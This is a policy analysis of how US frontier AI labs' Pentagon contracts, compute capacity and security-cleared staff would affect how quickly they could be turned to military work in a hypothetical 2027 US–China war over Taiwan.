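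Smaller systems can be installed on the military's own premises, as the disconnected version of Google's cloud can, or at government laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories share. Venado has about 2,500 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, which together equal 0.15 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using by the end of that year. The government owns the chips, so the agreement gives it access to OpenAI's model but not to OpenAI's computing power.

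No official count of the AI chips in the classified regions appears to be public. The best published figure is the nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity that Amazon plans to build for government customers, at a cost of up to $50 billion. Amazon expected to start building in 2026. Based on Epoch's figures for chips per megawatt, that capacity would be about 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic used for everything at the end of 2025, though newer chips could provide more.

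The Pentagon would get only part of Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon says more than 11,000 government agencies use its cloud, and it hasn't announced how it would divide the capacity among its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. It also hasn't said when the capacity will be ready, so most of it might not be available for a war in the next year or two.

The military is also offering land. In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for data centers at nine sites, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and the Pine Bluff Arsenal (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). It will not consider a data center without a power plant. The power projects must be able to supply electricity through a 14-day grid failure, according to the Russian technology report *ЦОД с боеприпасами* ("Data center with ammunition", ServerNews, 2026).

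These would be commercial data centers on land leased long-term from the Army, which wouldn't automatically get any of their chips. Guarded land and a separate power supply would make it easier to build secure servers there later, and the Army could ask for a share of the capacity as part of the rent. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) reports that some members of Congress already object to the Pentagon leasing base land to data center companies.

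The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has similar plans. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Here too, owning the land would not by itself give the government a claim on the computers.

The government can also support commercial data centers that it might later want to use. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), which refers to the American name for the war with Iran, reports that when opponents of AI data centers in Mississippi sued over pollution, the Justice Department argued that national security required the sites. That argument may help keep a data center open, but it doesn't reserve any of the center's capacity for the military.

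### How large is a Pentagon contract next to a lab's compute bill?

Each lab's 2025 contract had a ceiling of $200 million. If the Pentagon paid the full amount in equal parts over two years and the lab spent it all on compute, the lab would spend $100 million a year on compute from the contract.

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the contract would cover 0.2 percent of that, or about 18 hours of computing. Anthropic no longer has its contract, but its accounts are a useful check because they are more recent. It spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean. At that rate, $100 million would be 0.25 percent of its annual spending of $39.4 billion.

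These assumptions favor a high estimate of the Pentagon's share. At signing, it committed only about $2 million to each lab, which would pay for about 21 minutes of OpenAI's computing. The share will also shrink if the labs grow as planned. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes an OpenAI projection of about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. $100 million would be 0.06 percent of the average annual spending in that projection.

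This estimate covers only one contract, and the military pays for some of its use of labs' models through other companies, such as Palantir or cloud providers. But even if total military spending on OpenAI's models were ten times this estimate, it would equal only 2 percent of the company's compute bill. Losing that revenue would barely affect a lab, so the Pentagon has little commercial power to demand more capacity.

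The Pentagon could get much more compute in peacetime by paying for it. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company said this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year deals, but a buyer with enough money could evidently find a lot of capacity at short notice. That might no longer be true if a war over Taiwan stopped deliveries of new chips and every lab tried to keep the ones it had.

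### How many chips would a million heavy users need?

The second estimate is about use rather than money. It asks what share of OpenAI's chips the military would need if a million of its people used a frontier model heavily every day. The first two assumptions come from Epoch, and the others are round numbers chosen for illustration:

- OpenAI has 1.74 million H100-equivalents and uses half of them, about 870,000, for inference.
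- Those chips serve one billion users.
- An ordinary user sends three requests a day.
- A heavy military user sends 60 requests a day. Each takes five times as much computing as an ordinary request, because it includes long documents.
- Requests arrive evenly throughout the day.

The billion ordinary users send 3 billion requests a day. The million military users send 60 million, which take as much computing as 300 million ordinary requests. The military users would therefore need a tenth of OpenAI's inference chips, or about 87,000 H100-equivalents, which is 5 percent of all the company's chips.

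OpenAI has more chips now than at the end of 2025. Epoch cites forecasts that imply roughly four times as much computing power by the end of 2026, which would reduce the military's share to just over 1 percent. The last column of the table uses that larger total and assumes that the computing needed per request stays the same.

| Use | H100-equivalents needed | Share of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | Share if its computing power quadruples |
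|---|---|---|---|
| A million ordinary chat users | 870 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| A million heavy chat users | 87,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 10,000 video feeds | 250,000 | 14% | 4% |
| A million agents that never stop | 2.1 million | 120% | 30% |

The estimate for chat could easily be several times too high or too low. It may be too high because OpenAI's inference chips also serve programmers and businesses, whose software sends far more requests than a person typing, so an ordinary request would take less computing than the estimate assumes. It may be too low because military users mostly work at the same hours, and secure servers idle at night can't serve civilians in another time zone. If the busiest hour needed three times the average capacity, the military would need about 260,000 H100-equivalents.

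Actual use has been much lighter. In its first five months, GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users sent "tens of millions of prompts", according to DefenseScoop. If the total was 50 million, users sent about 330,000 prompts a day, an average of one per user every four days. If each prompt took as much computing as a heavy user's, about 480 H100-equivalents could have handled them all. The Pentagon also counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, but not how much work they did.

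Agents that run constantly would need far more computing power. If each of the million people had one agent that sent a request every minute, and each request were as large as a heavy user's, the agents would send 24 times as many requests as the heavy chat users. They would need 2.1 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. If only 50,000 people had such an agent, the military would need about 105,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than for a million people chatting.

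Analyzing sensor data could also use a lot of computing power. If a frontier model examined one image per second from each of 10,000 military drone and camera feeds, and each image took as much computing as an ordinary chat request, the work would require about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The military would probably use smaller vision software to screen the images first and send the frontier model only those that looked interesting. If that was one image in a hundred, the frontier model would need only 2,500 H100-equivalents. The system's design could therefore affect computing demand more than the number of people or sensors it serves.

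If a tenth of Amazon's planned 1.3-gigawatt expansion went to military AI on classified networks, it would provide about 100,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents. That would be ample for a million heavy chat users if their requests were spread out, but it would support only about 5 or 6 percent of a million agents. A military that expected to use agents widely would need to plan for a much larger shortage.

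### What agreement would reach the rest?

Today's ties reach a small part of the labs' inference capacity. The Pentagon can benefit from a lab's training compute by using the next model it produces, but it has no known right to decide what the training chips are used for or to take them over.

To get more inference, the Pentagon would probably benefit most from an agreement with a cloud company. The agreement would have to guarantee a specific number of chips at a specific security level, since a promise of "capacity" in a commercial data center wouldn't help with Secret work. The Pentagon would also need to pay for the chips before a war. At $2 per chip-hour, reserving 87,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.5 billion a year, 15 times the annual cost in the first estimate. To reduce waste, civilian agencies could use some of the reserve in peacetime if they agreed to give it up in an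 emergency.

To use a lab's training compute, the Pentagon would need an agreement with the lab and the owner of the chips. The agreement would have to specify which chips the lab would give up, how soon, and who would pay for them. Otherwise Anthropic, for example, might still owe Amazon its minimum payments for chips the military was using.

With an agreement in place, a lab might be able to turn a training cluster over to unclassified military inference within days. Labs regularly save the state of a training run, so they can pause it and resume later without losing much. The same chips can often handle both training and inference. Anthropic, for example, uses more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude".

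Secret work would take much longer to start, because the cloud company would first have to separate the site from its commercial network and get it approved. A campus with one main tenant, as Project Rainier appears to have, should be easier to convert than a data center that thousands of customers share, because the owner could move that tenant out and secure the whole site. The Pentagon could shorten the conversion by paying for some of the physical changes while the campus was still in commercial use.

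A still more ambitious agreement would let the Pentagon use the training cluster to build a new military model. The chips could stay in a commercial data center if the training data were unclassified. But if the agreement covered only the chips, the Pentagon would have few people who knew how to train a frontier model on them.

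## Which lab staff could be moved to war work, and who would refuse?

OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment requires it to place engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its AI system. The Intercept reports that these engineers can go to "service components, and theatre components" as well as combatant commands. One might work at the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, for example, and another with an Air Force staff in Japan.

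These engineers put finished models to use. Training a new model for the military would require researchers, who are harder to clear for secret work and may be more likely to refuse it. A lab could send already-cleared engineers to a military headquarters within days but could still need many months to assemble a team for secret research.

### What do embedded engineers do?

OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes what the industry calls forward-deployed engineers, who work beside defense and intelligence officials, find out what they need, and build software around an OpenAI model to meet those needs. They may travel up to half the time. Candidates should ideally have at least five years' experience and an active TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret, with access to sensitive intelligence).

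The war with Iran showed how quickly embedded specialists can build tools. When it began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, moved its own data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks. The command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, wanted a basic working version of each tool within 24 hours. One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that could affect the command's work, such as new limits on flying over a country. Later it could also summarize the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours.

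Those specialists worked for the command, not for an AI lab, and built their tools in Palantir's Maven. They already knew the cargo data, which an OpenAI engineer would have had to learn. The military can therefore do much of this work without lab staff. A lab's engineers would be most useful when the problem was in the model, for instance if it refused requests or misread a type of document.

Researchers who train models choose the data, design the training run, and test whether the new model is better. An embedded engineer can connect a model to sonar recordings, but if the model can't distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat, a researcher has to train it further.

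According to an OpenAI advertisement for a head of government cyber work, the company's government team is responsible for delivery, while separate research and safety teams still measure what the models can do and reduce their risks. Embedded engineers pass feedback to the researchers but don't direct them.

Some researchers already have a role in military work. OpenAI promised to keep safety and alignment researchers with clearances "in the loop", partly to help improve its systems over time. Biddle found that the February amendment has a section titled "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models for national security. The government blacked out the text of that section, so "refinement" could mean a few people fine-tuning an existing model or a much larger project.

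None of the labs appears to have published the size of its government team. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic had forward-deployed engineers on its Pentagon work. Such teams needn't be large. Five engineers at each of the 11 combatant commands would total 55, about 2 percent of a lab with 3,000 specialists. OpenAI has advertised for a security specialist in San Francisco with experience arranging access to highly restricted programs, so it is probably preparing to have more than a handful of staff with clearances.

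### The Army's part-time executives

The Army can also commission people from AI companies as officers. In June 2025 it formed Detachment 201, a Reserve unit of senior technology executives who serve part-time as advisers. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists the first four members, all of whom became lieutenant colonels: Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Palantir's Shyam Sankar; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company. Three more executives joined in June 2026, none from a frontier lab.

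The new officers signed eight-year Reserve contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). They must pass fitness tests and qualify with a weapon, but they can take a partly online course instead of the usual six weeks of training. A new part-time officer of their rank earns roughly $10,000 a year, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). If all seven served only the minimum, the Army would get 784 hours a year, about 40 percent of one full-time job.

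The first four tech executives in Detachment 201 helped the Army place software developers with operational units, look for ways to speed up munitions production, and adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Army has published few details, so it is hard to tell how much difference they made.

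Critics worry about conflicts of interest because the officers' companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The rules may have become stricter since the unit began. Military.com reported in a 2025 headline that the executives would not recuse themselves from Pentagon business. A year later, an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that officers must recuse themselves from anything affecting their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures, Army lawyers review each of their tasks, and they cannot help choose vendors. Sankar can't work on any AI program in his Army role.

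These rules would make Detachment 201 a poor way to turn a lab to war work. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, calls the executives "deployable assets", so the Army could presumably call up Bosworth full-time in a war. But he couldn't help move Meta's chips or researchers to military projects, the task where his knowledge would be most valuable. By June 2026, Weil had left OpenAI, making Bosworth the only one of the seven who still worked for a leading lab, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

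The Army is also recruiting less senior people. Specialists with three to five years in technology jobs can become lieutenants or captains and serve with operational units or command staffs. The Army says it has cut the time needed to bring in such experts from more than 18 months to about six, which is still slow for the start of a war. The recruit would also have to leave her lab's work, at least for a while, and accept military pay. Under an ordinary contract between the lab and the Pentagon, she could stay at the lab and do military work for her usual salary.

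Title VII of the Defense Production Act also lets the president set up a pool of volunteer industry executives whom the government could call into service, according to the Congressional Research Service. The pool is usually called the National Defense Executive Reserve. It is unclear whether any agency maintains one today or whether anyone from an AI lab belongs to it. Its members could be useful if the government had to ration AI chips, because few officials know which training runs a lab can safely interrupt. But the pool consists of volunteer executives, so it wouldn't give the military a team that can train a model.

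### How many researchers could join a secret project?

The first obstacle is the wait for a personal security clearance, which has recently averaged about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance. A wartime rush of applicants would lengthen the wait unless the government hired more investigators or granted more interim clearances. OpenAI can avoid the delay for embedded engineers by hiring people who already have clearances. That is much harder for researchers, because very few people with clearances are likely to have trained a frontier model.

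Many researchers can't get a security clearance. Katrina Mulligan, who directs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a conference that roughly half of the company's research team "aren't U.S. persons", according to ClearanceJobs. US persons include permanent residents, but a clearance normally requires citizenship, so probably more than half of the team can't do secret work. Other labs don't seem to have published comparable figures.

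A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, including 500 US persons, 400 of whom are citizens. If 50 of those citizens already have clearances, a secret project can start with 50 people. After about eight months it could have 400, but only if the other 350 citizens all applied, the government approved them all, and the lab took all 400 off other work.

The lab might also depend heavily on a few people. Perhaps only ten of the 1,000 know how to keep a training run stable across 100,000 chips, and six of those ten are foreign citizens. The secret project could then use at most four of them, and the lab would also need those four for its next commercial model.

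Much of the research wouldn't have to be secret. A researcher with a clearance could watch a model fail on classified sonar recordings, then ask colleagues without clearances to improve its performance on public recordings of ships. They wouldn't need to know what had gone wrong or why it mattered. This would work best for general abilities such as understanding sound or planning a long task. It would work less well for weapons, because US export rules generally require a government license to share even unclassified technical data about them with anyone who isn't a US person.

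In a war with China, the government might also want labs to restrict what Chinese citizens on their staff could see. A lab that lost those researchers would have fewer people for both commercial and military work, so it would be less willing to give up others to the military.

### How have staff resisted?

The best-known revolt was at Google in 2018, over Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the program, and about a dozen resigned. The signers were about 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, which had more than 80,000 employees. Google let the contract expire and published its pledge not to build weapons. Axios suggested in February 2026 that the labs might still fear a similar revolt among their engineers.

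Later protests at Google achieved less. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, again about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, TIME reported. In April 2025, two months after Google deleted its pledge, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the company's military ties. A year later Google agreed to put Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher, publicly criticized the contract's limits, but the agreement stayed in place.

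OpenAI's leaders worked harder to persuade their staff. Fortune reported that Sasha Baker, head of national security policy, and Mulligan spoke at an all-hands meeting about the Pentagon deal. The Information reported that after the company announced the agreement, Mulligan, chief executive Sam Altman, and Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, tried to calm employees' concerns. On March 2 OpenAI announced stronger limits on surveillance. Customers were also uninstalling ChatGPT that weekend, so employees' concerns were probably not the only reason for the change.

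The stronger limits didn't satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who managed a hardware team in OpenAI's robotics division. She resigned over the deal in March, according to an AFP story on Space War. Her departure was a loss for the robotics team, but it would hardly have delayed the military's use of ChatGPT. In July the company published its principles for national security work after holding "listening sessions across the company", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process. Employees could influence the rules through these sessions, but the Pentagon deal continued.

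Some OpenAI and Google employees also backed Anthropic's court challenge in California, according to FedScoop. They were objecting to the government's treatment of a competitor, and most may have been willing to keep working on models that the military also used.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so employees who opposed them had no reason to protest against their managers. This could make Anthropic the hardest lab to compel. If the government ordered it to retrain Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, its researchers would hear the order from executives who had publicly argued against it.

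### Do most staff now accept military work?

There is good evidence that some lab staff are willing to do military work. OpenAI openly recruits engineers to serve defense and intelligence customers, though its own policy banned military use before 2024. All the leading labs now permit most military uses of their models, though Anthropic still bans two, and none is known to have lost a large part of its staff as a result. Senior people from Meta and OpenAI have joined the Army Reserve.

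Interest in part-time service also seems strong. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the Navy received about 300 applications for 10 places in its new Innovation Unit. The unit will match founders and chief executives from private companies with 15 reservists who already work at Silicon Valley firms. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy official in charge of personnel, admits that the Navy can't compete with those firms on pay, but hopes to attract people by offering important problems to work on and a chance to serve their country.

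Applicants to the Navy are a poor sample of lab researchers, though. They volunteered for part-time service, and the Navy was mainly looking for founders and chief executives. Opposition inside any one lab could be strong even with three hundred volunteers from the whole technology industry.

Employees' silence is also ambiguous. A researcher who says nothing might approve of military work, or she might dislike it but own valuable shares in the company and have no part in the military project. Most lab employees have never had to decide whether to do military work, because the military used models they were building anyway. They would face a much harder decision if their manager asked them to spend the next year improving a model's ability to find targets.

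### Would refusal slow conversion in a major war?

If lab staff refused war work, it would barely affect the military's use of existing models. Supporting that use takes few lab employees, and integrators and the military's own specialists can do much of it. Refusing would also do little to keep a lab's chips from being used for war work, because a cloud company's own engineers could run the lab's existing model on them.

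Directed research is different because the government has little power over individual researchers. A rated order can make a company accept military work, but it can't stop an employee from resigning, and the government couldn't draft her unless Congress brought back conscription. Even then, if her results were weak, the government might not be able to tell whether she was holding back or the problem was hard.

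Some objections would probably fade once a major war began. If China attacked American bases, people who had signed a protest letter might volunteer to help. They might be less willing if they thought the United States had started the war unnecessarily. Researchers from other countries might feel no duty to help in either case. Mulligan says OpenAI's international team shares certain democratic values but has "no single worldview".

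Other objections would be harder to overcome. Much of the opposition in 2026 was to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to military work in general. A war could make those uses seem more necessary without making them less dangerous. An employee who would gladly train a model to detect incoming missiles might still refuse to train one that tracks Americans.

Even so, refusal would have to be very common to stop a project outright. Suppose the military wanted 100 researchers from the hypothetical lab's 400 citizens. At the 5 percent rate of Google's protest letters, only 20 would object. The true number would probably be higher, since the people who signed those letters were asking the company to give up contracts, while these researchers would be asked to do the work themselves. But even if 300 refused, the lab could still fill its team, provided the other 100 had the right skills.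 If AI agents took over more of the research, the lab could manage with fewer people.

Refusals by a few key people could do more damage. If two of the four citizens who could keep a large training run stable resigned, the project might lose months while others learned the work. The lab could try to keep them by letting them work only on defensive projects or by tightening the limits on military use of the model, as OpenAI did with surveillance.

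At most labs, citizenship rules and security clearances would probably delay a large secret project more than refusals would. The main exception would be a lab whose leaders also opposed the work. A willing lab can replace or at least reassign a researcher who refuses, but a lab like Anthropic might make little effort to do either.

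## How would these ties change the timetable in a US–China war?

Suppose a war over Taiwan begins on March 1, 2027, and the Pentagon asks the American frontier labs for help the same day. In one version, the labs have the ties they had at the end of 2026. In the other, they have made no deals with the Pentagon or defense firms since the start of 2024, and they drop their old bans on military use only when the war begins. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much time the ties would save.

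Both versions assume equally good models and the same government data centers. Both also include Palantir's Maven Smart System, but it has no frontier model in the version without ties. Assuming the same data centers probably makes that version look too favorable, because cloud companies would have had less reason to build secure capacity if no lab's model could run on it.

The table's last column gives the closest interval measured since 2024, if there is one. Entries marked "Guess" go well beyond that evidence.

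| Date and resource | With today's ties | With no ties since 2024 | Closest measured interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2027: models | Several labs' models in classified use | Open-weight models only (guess) | 4 days to settle OpenAI's classified deal |
| March 8, 2027: compute | Existing secure servers | The same servers | None; suppliers have 10 to 15 working days to answer most rated orders |
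| March 8, 2027: staff | Engineers already placed with the military | A few borrowed specialists (guess) | About 2 days to transfer an existing clearance |
| June 1, 2027: models | New versions, some on their release day | One lab's model, for unclassified work (guess) | 54 days from order to launch for GenAI.mil |
| June 1, 2027: compute | Slightly more secure capacity (guess) | The same (guess) | Still a bottleneck over 2 months into the Iran war |
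| June 1, 2027: staff | People who already had clearances | Fewer such people (guess) | 197 days for a first Secret clearance |
| March 1, 2028: models | Newer models, perhaps one built for the military (guess) | Several labs' models in classified use (guess) | 195 days to move 90 percent of classified work off Claude |
| March 1, 2028: compute | More secure servers, number unknown (guess) | The same (guess) | 9 months from the start of an Army investment program to a call for data centers |
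| March 1, 2028: staff | Many newly cleared researchers (guess) | Researchers still waiting for their lab's clearance (guess) | 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance; 18 months for Anthropic's facility clearance |

### After a week

In the first days of a war, the ties would make the most difference to how quickly the military could use the labs' models. Several labs' models are already on classified networks, so a headquarters that wanted to use them might need little more than new accounts.

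A lab without these ties would have to negotiate a contract from scratch, which would probably take longer than the four days OpenAI needed. After signing, the lab would still have to get its model onto a secure server.

The military would still have some language models, because it could download an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and run it on its own machines. These would probably be weaker than the labs' best models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, found that the United States has no open-weight models that can compete with China's on price and performance. But a weaker model might be good enough to summarize 200 intelligence reports overnight.

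Users' experience with a model could matter more than the model's quality. Without these ties, many of GenAI.mil's 2 million users would be learning to use a chatbot for military work in the first days of a war, when they would have the least time to find out what it gets wrong.

Compute would be almost the same in both versions. The Pentagon could send a cloud company a rated order, but the company might not have answered by March 8.

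### After three months

The Pentagon can install a model quickly when its leaders make it a priority. Joshua Marcuse, who directs defense strategy at Google's public-sector business, writes in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) that GenAI.mil launched 54 days after it was ordered. At that pace, a lab with no earlier ties to the Pentagon could have a model on an unclassified platform by April 24.

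That is probably too optimistic, because Google already had a contract when the 54 days began. The Pentagon announced that contract on July 14, 2025, and the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini 148 days later, on December 9. A lab that took as long from the start of the war would finish on July 27. By June 1, the Pentagon might therefore have one lab's model for unclassified work, or none.

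The other labs took longer to join GenAI.mil. At the launch, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, according to Vincent. In June, OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on August 31, 265 days after the launch. A government at war would surely hurry, but part of the delay was security testing, which officials might be reluctant to skip while China was trying to break into their networks.

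Today's ties would also get new model versions to the military quickly. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, which Marcuse calls unprecedented. Classified networks would probably get new versions later, because the Pentagon tests them before use.

The ties would do much less to relieve a shortage of compute. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that use of the department's networks had quadrupled during the Iran war and that "compute is a bottleneck", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He didn't say that any secure server had run out of capacity. Still, the problem remained at least two months into the war, even after eight companies had agreed to supply the classified networks.

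In either version, a researcher who applied for a first clearance on March 1 probably wouldn't have it by June 1. The labs could use only people who already had clearances, and OpenAI would have an advantage because it has been hiring such people for its government team.

### After a year

By March 2028, the labs without earlier ties could have caught up on much of the work of installing models. Moving most classified work off Claude and adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil each took less than a year. Without the earlier ties, integrators would have to build more of the connections from scratch, but several labs' models would probably still be in classified use before the year was over.

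But an installed model may not work as well as users need. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, early in the transition, and Vincent later quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying the change had "been great". Neither account includes test results. If Toh and Mullins's doubts are justified, catching up would take longer than the installation dates suggest.

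The ties could make a big difference to secret research after a year. With average waiting times, a researcher who applied on March 1 would have a Top Secret clearance by October 30. A lab with no earlier ties would also need a facility clearance. If that took 18 months, as Anthropic's did, the lab would wait until September 2028. The gap could be much smaller if the government granted an interim clearance or the researchers joined an integrator that already had a facility clearance.

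The number of secure servers after a year is the hardest entry to estimate. In February 2026 the Army started a program to attract private investment, and in late November it was still inviting developers to propose data centers on its bases, according to Wilkins. Converting an existing commercial data center should be faster than building one, but no one has measured how long it takes to convert a large AI campus for Secret work.

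The ties might get a frontier model into classified use four to nine months earlier. Four months is the time the hypothetical lab needed for integration, and nine is roughly how long ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil. The ties might save a few weeks at most on compute. These guesses may be too high, because wartime urgency would shorten the longest peacetime delays most.

### Would the ties slow the labs' own research?

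Completed contracts and security approvals could make it easier for the military to take resources from frontier development. Marcuse doesn't make this argument, but he writes that the military is increasingly competing with the rest of the economy for data centers, power and chips. He also writes that national security demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, "vastly outstrips" even optimistic forecasts of government supply.

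Marcuse's solution is for the Pentagon to move away from separate government data centers and find secure ways to use commercial ones. Google would benefit from that, so he has an interest in recommending it. At present, idle chips in commercial data centers can't be used for Secret work, which incidentally gives the labs' research some protection. If the Pentagon followed his advice, it could use those chips within days, and the existing ties would help it divert compute faster, as well as get access to models sooner.

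The ties might instead protect research, because a small share of the labs' inference could meet the military's needs. Stanley's figures are good evidence for this. He said that agentic workflows used 894 million tokens a day during the Iran war. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, said in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company's model APIs processed about 22 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, Google processed the military's daily total in about two and a half seconds.

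If military use rose a thousandfold, it would equal only about 41 minutes of Google's traffic, or 3 percent of a day. The comparison is rough, because large models use more computing power per token than small ones, and Stanley's figure may leave out ordinary chat. A military with a million agents running constantly would also need far more than this. But the Pentagon's agents apparently needed very little computing power by commercial standards against an enemy like Iran.

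Whether this would hold against China depends on whether the Pentagon was satisfied with existing models. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them to its command systems. If so, the Pentagon would have little reason to interrupt a training run, and might want to protect it because it would use the resulting model.

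The claim that ties protect research also depends on whether the government would take more from labs it had no ties with. This is plausible, since a Pentagon with no frontier model on its networks might demand a whole data center, or order a lab to build a military model immediately. But it is a guess, because no government has faced that situation since frontier models became useful.

Others emphasize limits that partnerships can't remove, such as those on staffing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the government has legal ways to bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, but that slow hiring, clearances and conflict-of-interest rules make these harder to use. It recommends that agencies list the experts they already have, which would be a simple way to save time at the start of a war.

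The largest risk to compute is the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, warn that if China took the island, it could erase America's best hope of keeping its AI lead. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that fighting would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip production. It adds that even if China took over the island, it would struggle to get the engineers to cooperate, so the main effect would be that everyone lost access to Taiwanese chips.

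Suppose a lab has 1 million chips and expects another million within a year. If the war stops the deliveries, the lab loses the million chips it expected, whether or not it has a Pentagon contract. If the Pentagon then takes 5 percent of the chips the lab already has, the lab loses another 50,000. Its research would lose 20 times as many chips to the halted deliveries as to the diversion.

A chip shortage would probably disrupt training first. During the war with Iran, an article in the Taipei Times (2026) noted that the labs could delay training their next models while they sold existing ones to businesses. A lab short of chips might make the same choice in a war with China, because it depends on revenue from its customers, which would include the Pentagon.

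The shortage of chips would therefore probably slow frontier development more than the ties would. The law seems less likely to determine the timetable, since a rated order for an existing model could take effect within weeks. It would be a serious obstacle mainly if the government wanted to force a lab to retrain a model.

The ties could still affect how soon the military starts using a particular set of chips. If the Pentagon and a lab both wanted a cloud company's 50,000 spare chips, a Pentagon with working software and a million trained users could start using them immediately. Without those users, it might leave the chips to the lab for another few months.

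### Which lab could convert fastest?

Google could probably turn to military work fastest because it designs its own chips, owns its data centers and already supplies Gemini to the Pentagon. Its managers could move chips between customers and research without a partner's consent. But Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", so it would have to take chips for military work from other uses. Google had also just started its most ambitious training run, for Gemini 4. If a war had begun that month, its executives might have had to choose between delaying Gemini 4 and giving cloud customers less computing capacity.

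SpaceX, which owns xAI, also controls its own infrastructure, though it has rented one of its largest data centers, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Vincent reports that Grok's supplier on GenAI.mil is Starshield AI, which shares its name with SpaceX's satellite service for governments. Elon Musk could agree to or refuse a military request faster than a lab and three cloud companies could.

OpenAI has the contracts and the engineers, but to take a large block of chips out of training, it might have to negotiate with the chips' owners over who would pay. The government could go to those owners directly but would still need OpenAI's help to get a new model.

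Meta wasn't among the eight companies that agreed to supply the classified networks. In a war, it might be most useful as a source of chips, since those it uses to rank ads could be diverted to military work.

Anthropic is the hardest case to predict because the Pentagon has excluded its models. If the Pentagon lifted that exclusion, Anthropic could resume military work much faster than a new lab could start it, because it has already been through the slow steps. Palantir would have to reconnect Claude and the Pentagon would have to test it again, which might take a few weeks to a few months.

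The exclusion could also make the Pentagon more willing to take chips from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Taking 50,000 chips from OpenAI might delay a model the Pentagon planned to use, whereas if it took them from Anthropic, through Amazon or Google, it would lose nothing it was allowed to use. But the National Security Agency's reported interest in Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that parts of the government would object.

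### How closely do China's labs work with its military?

How quickly China turned its AI to military use would affect how much the Pentagon asked of American labs. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the People's Liberation Army can download them and run them on isolated networks without a partnership with the lab or a contract that overrides the lab's usage policy.

Procurement records show that the PLA wants to do this. McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have studied thousands of the PLA's AI-related documents. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for one to command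 a group of unmanned vehicles.

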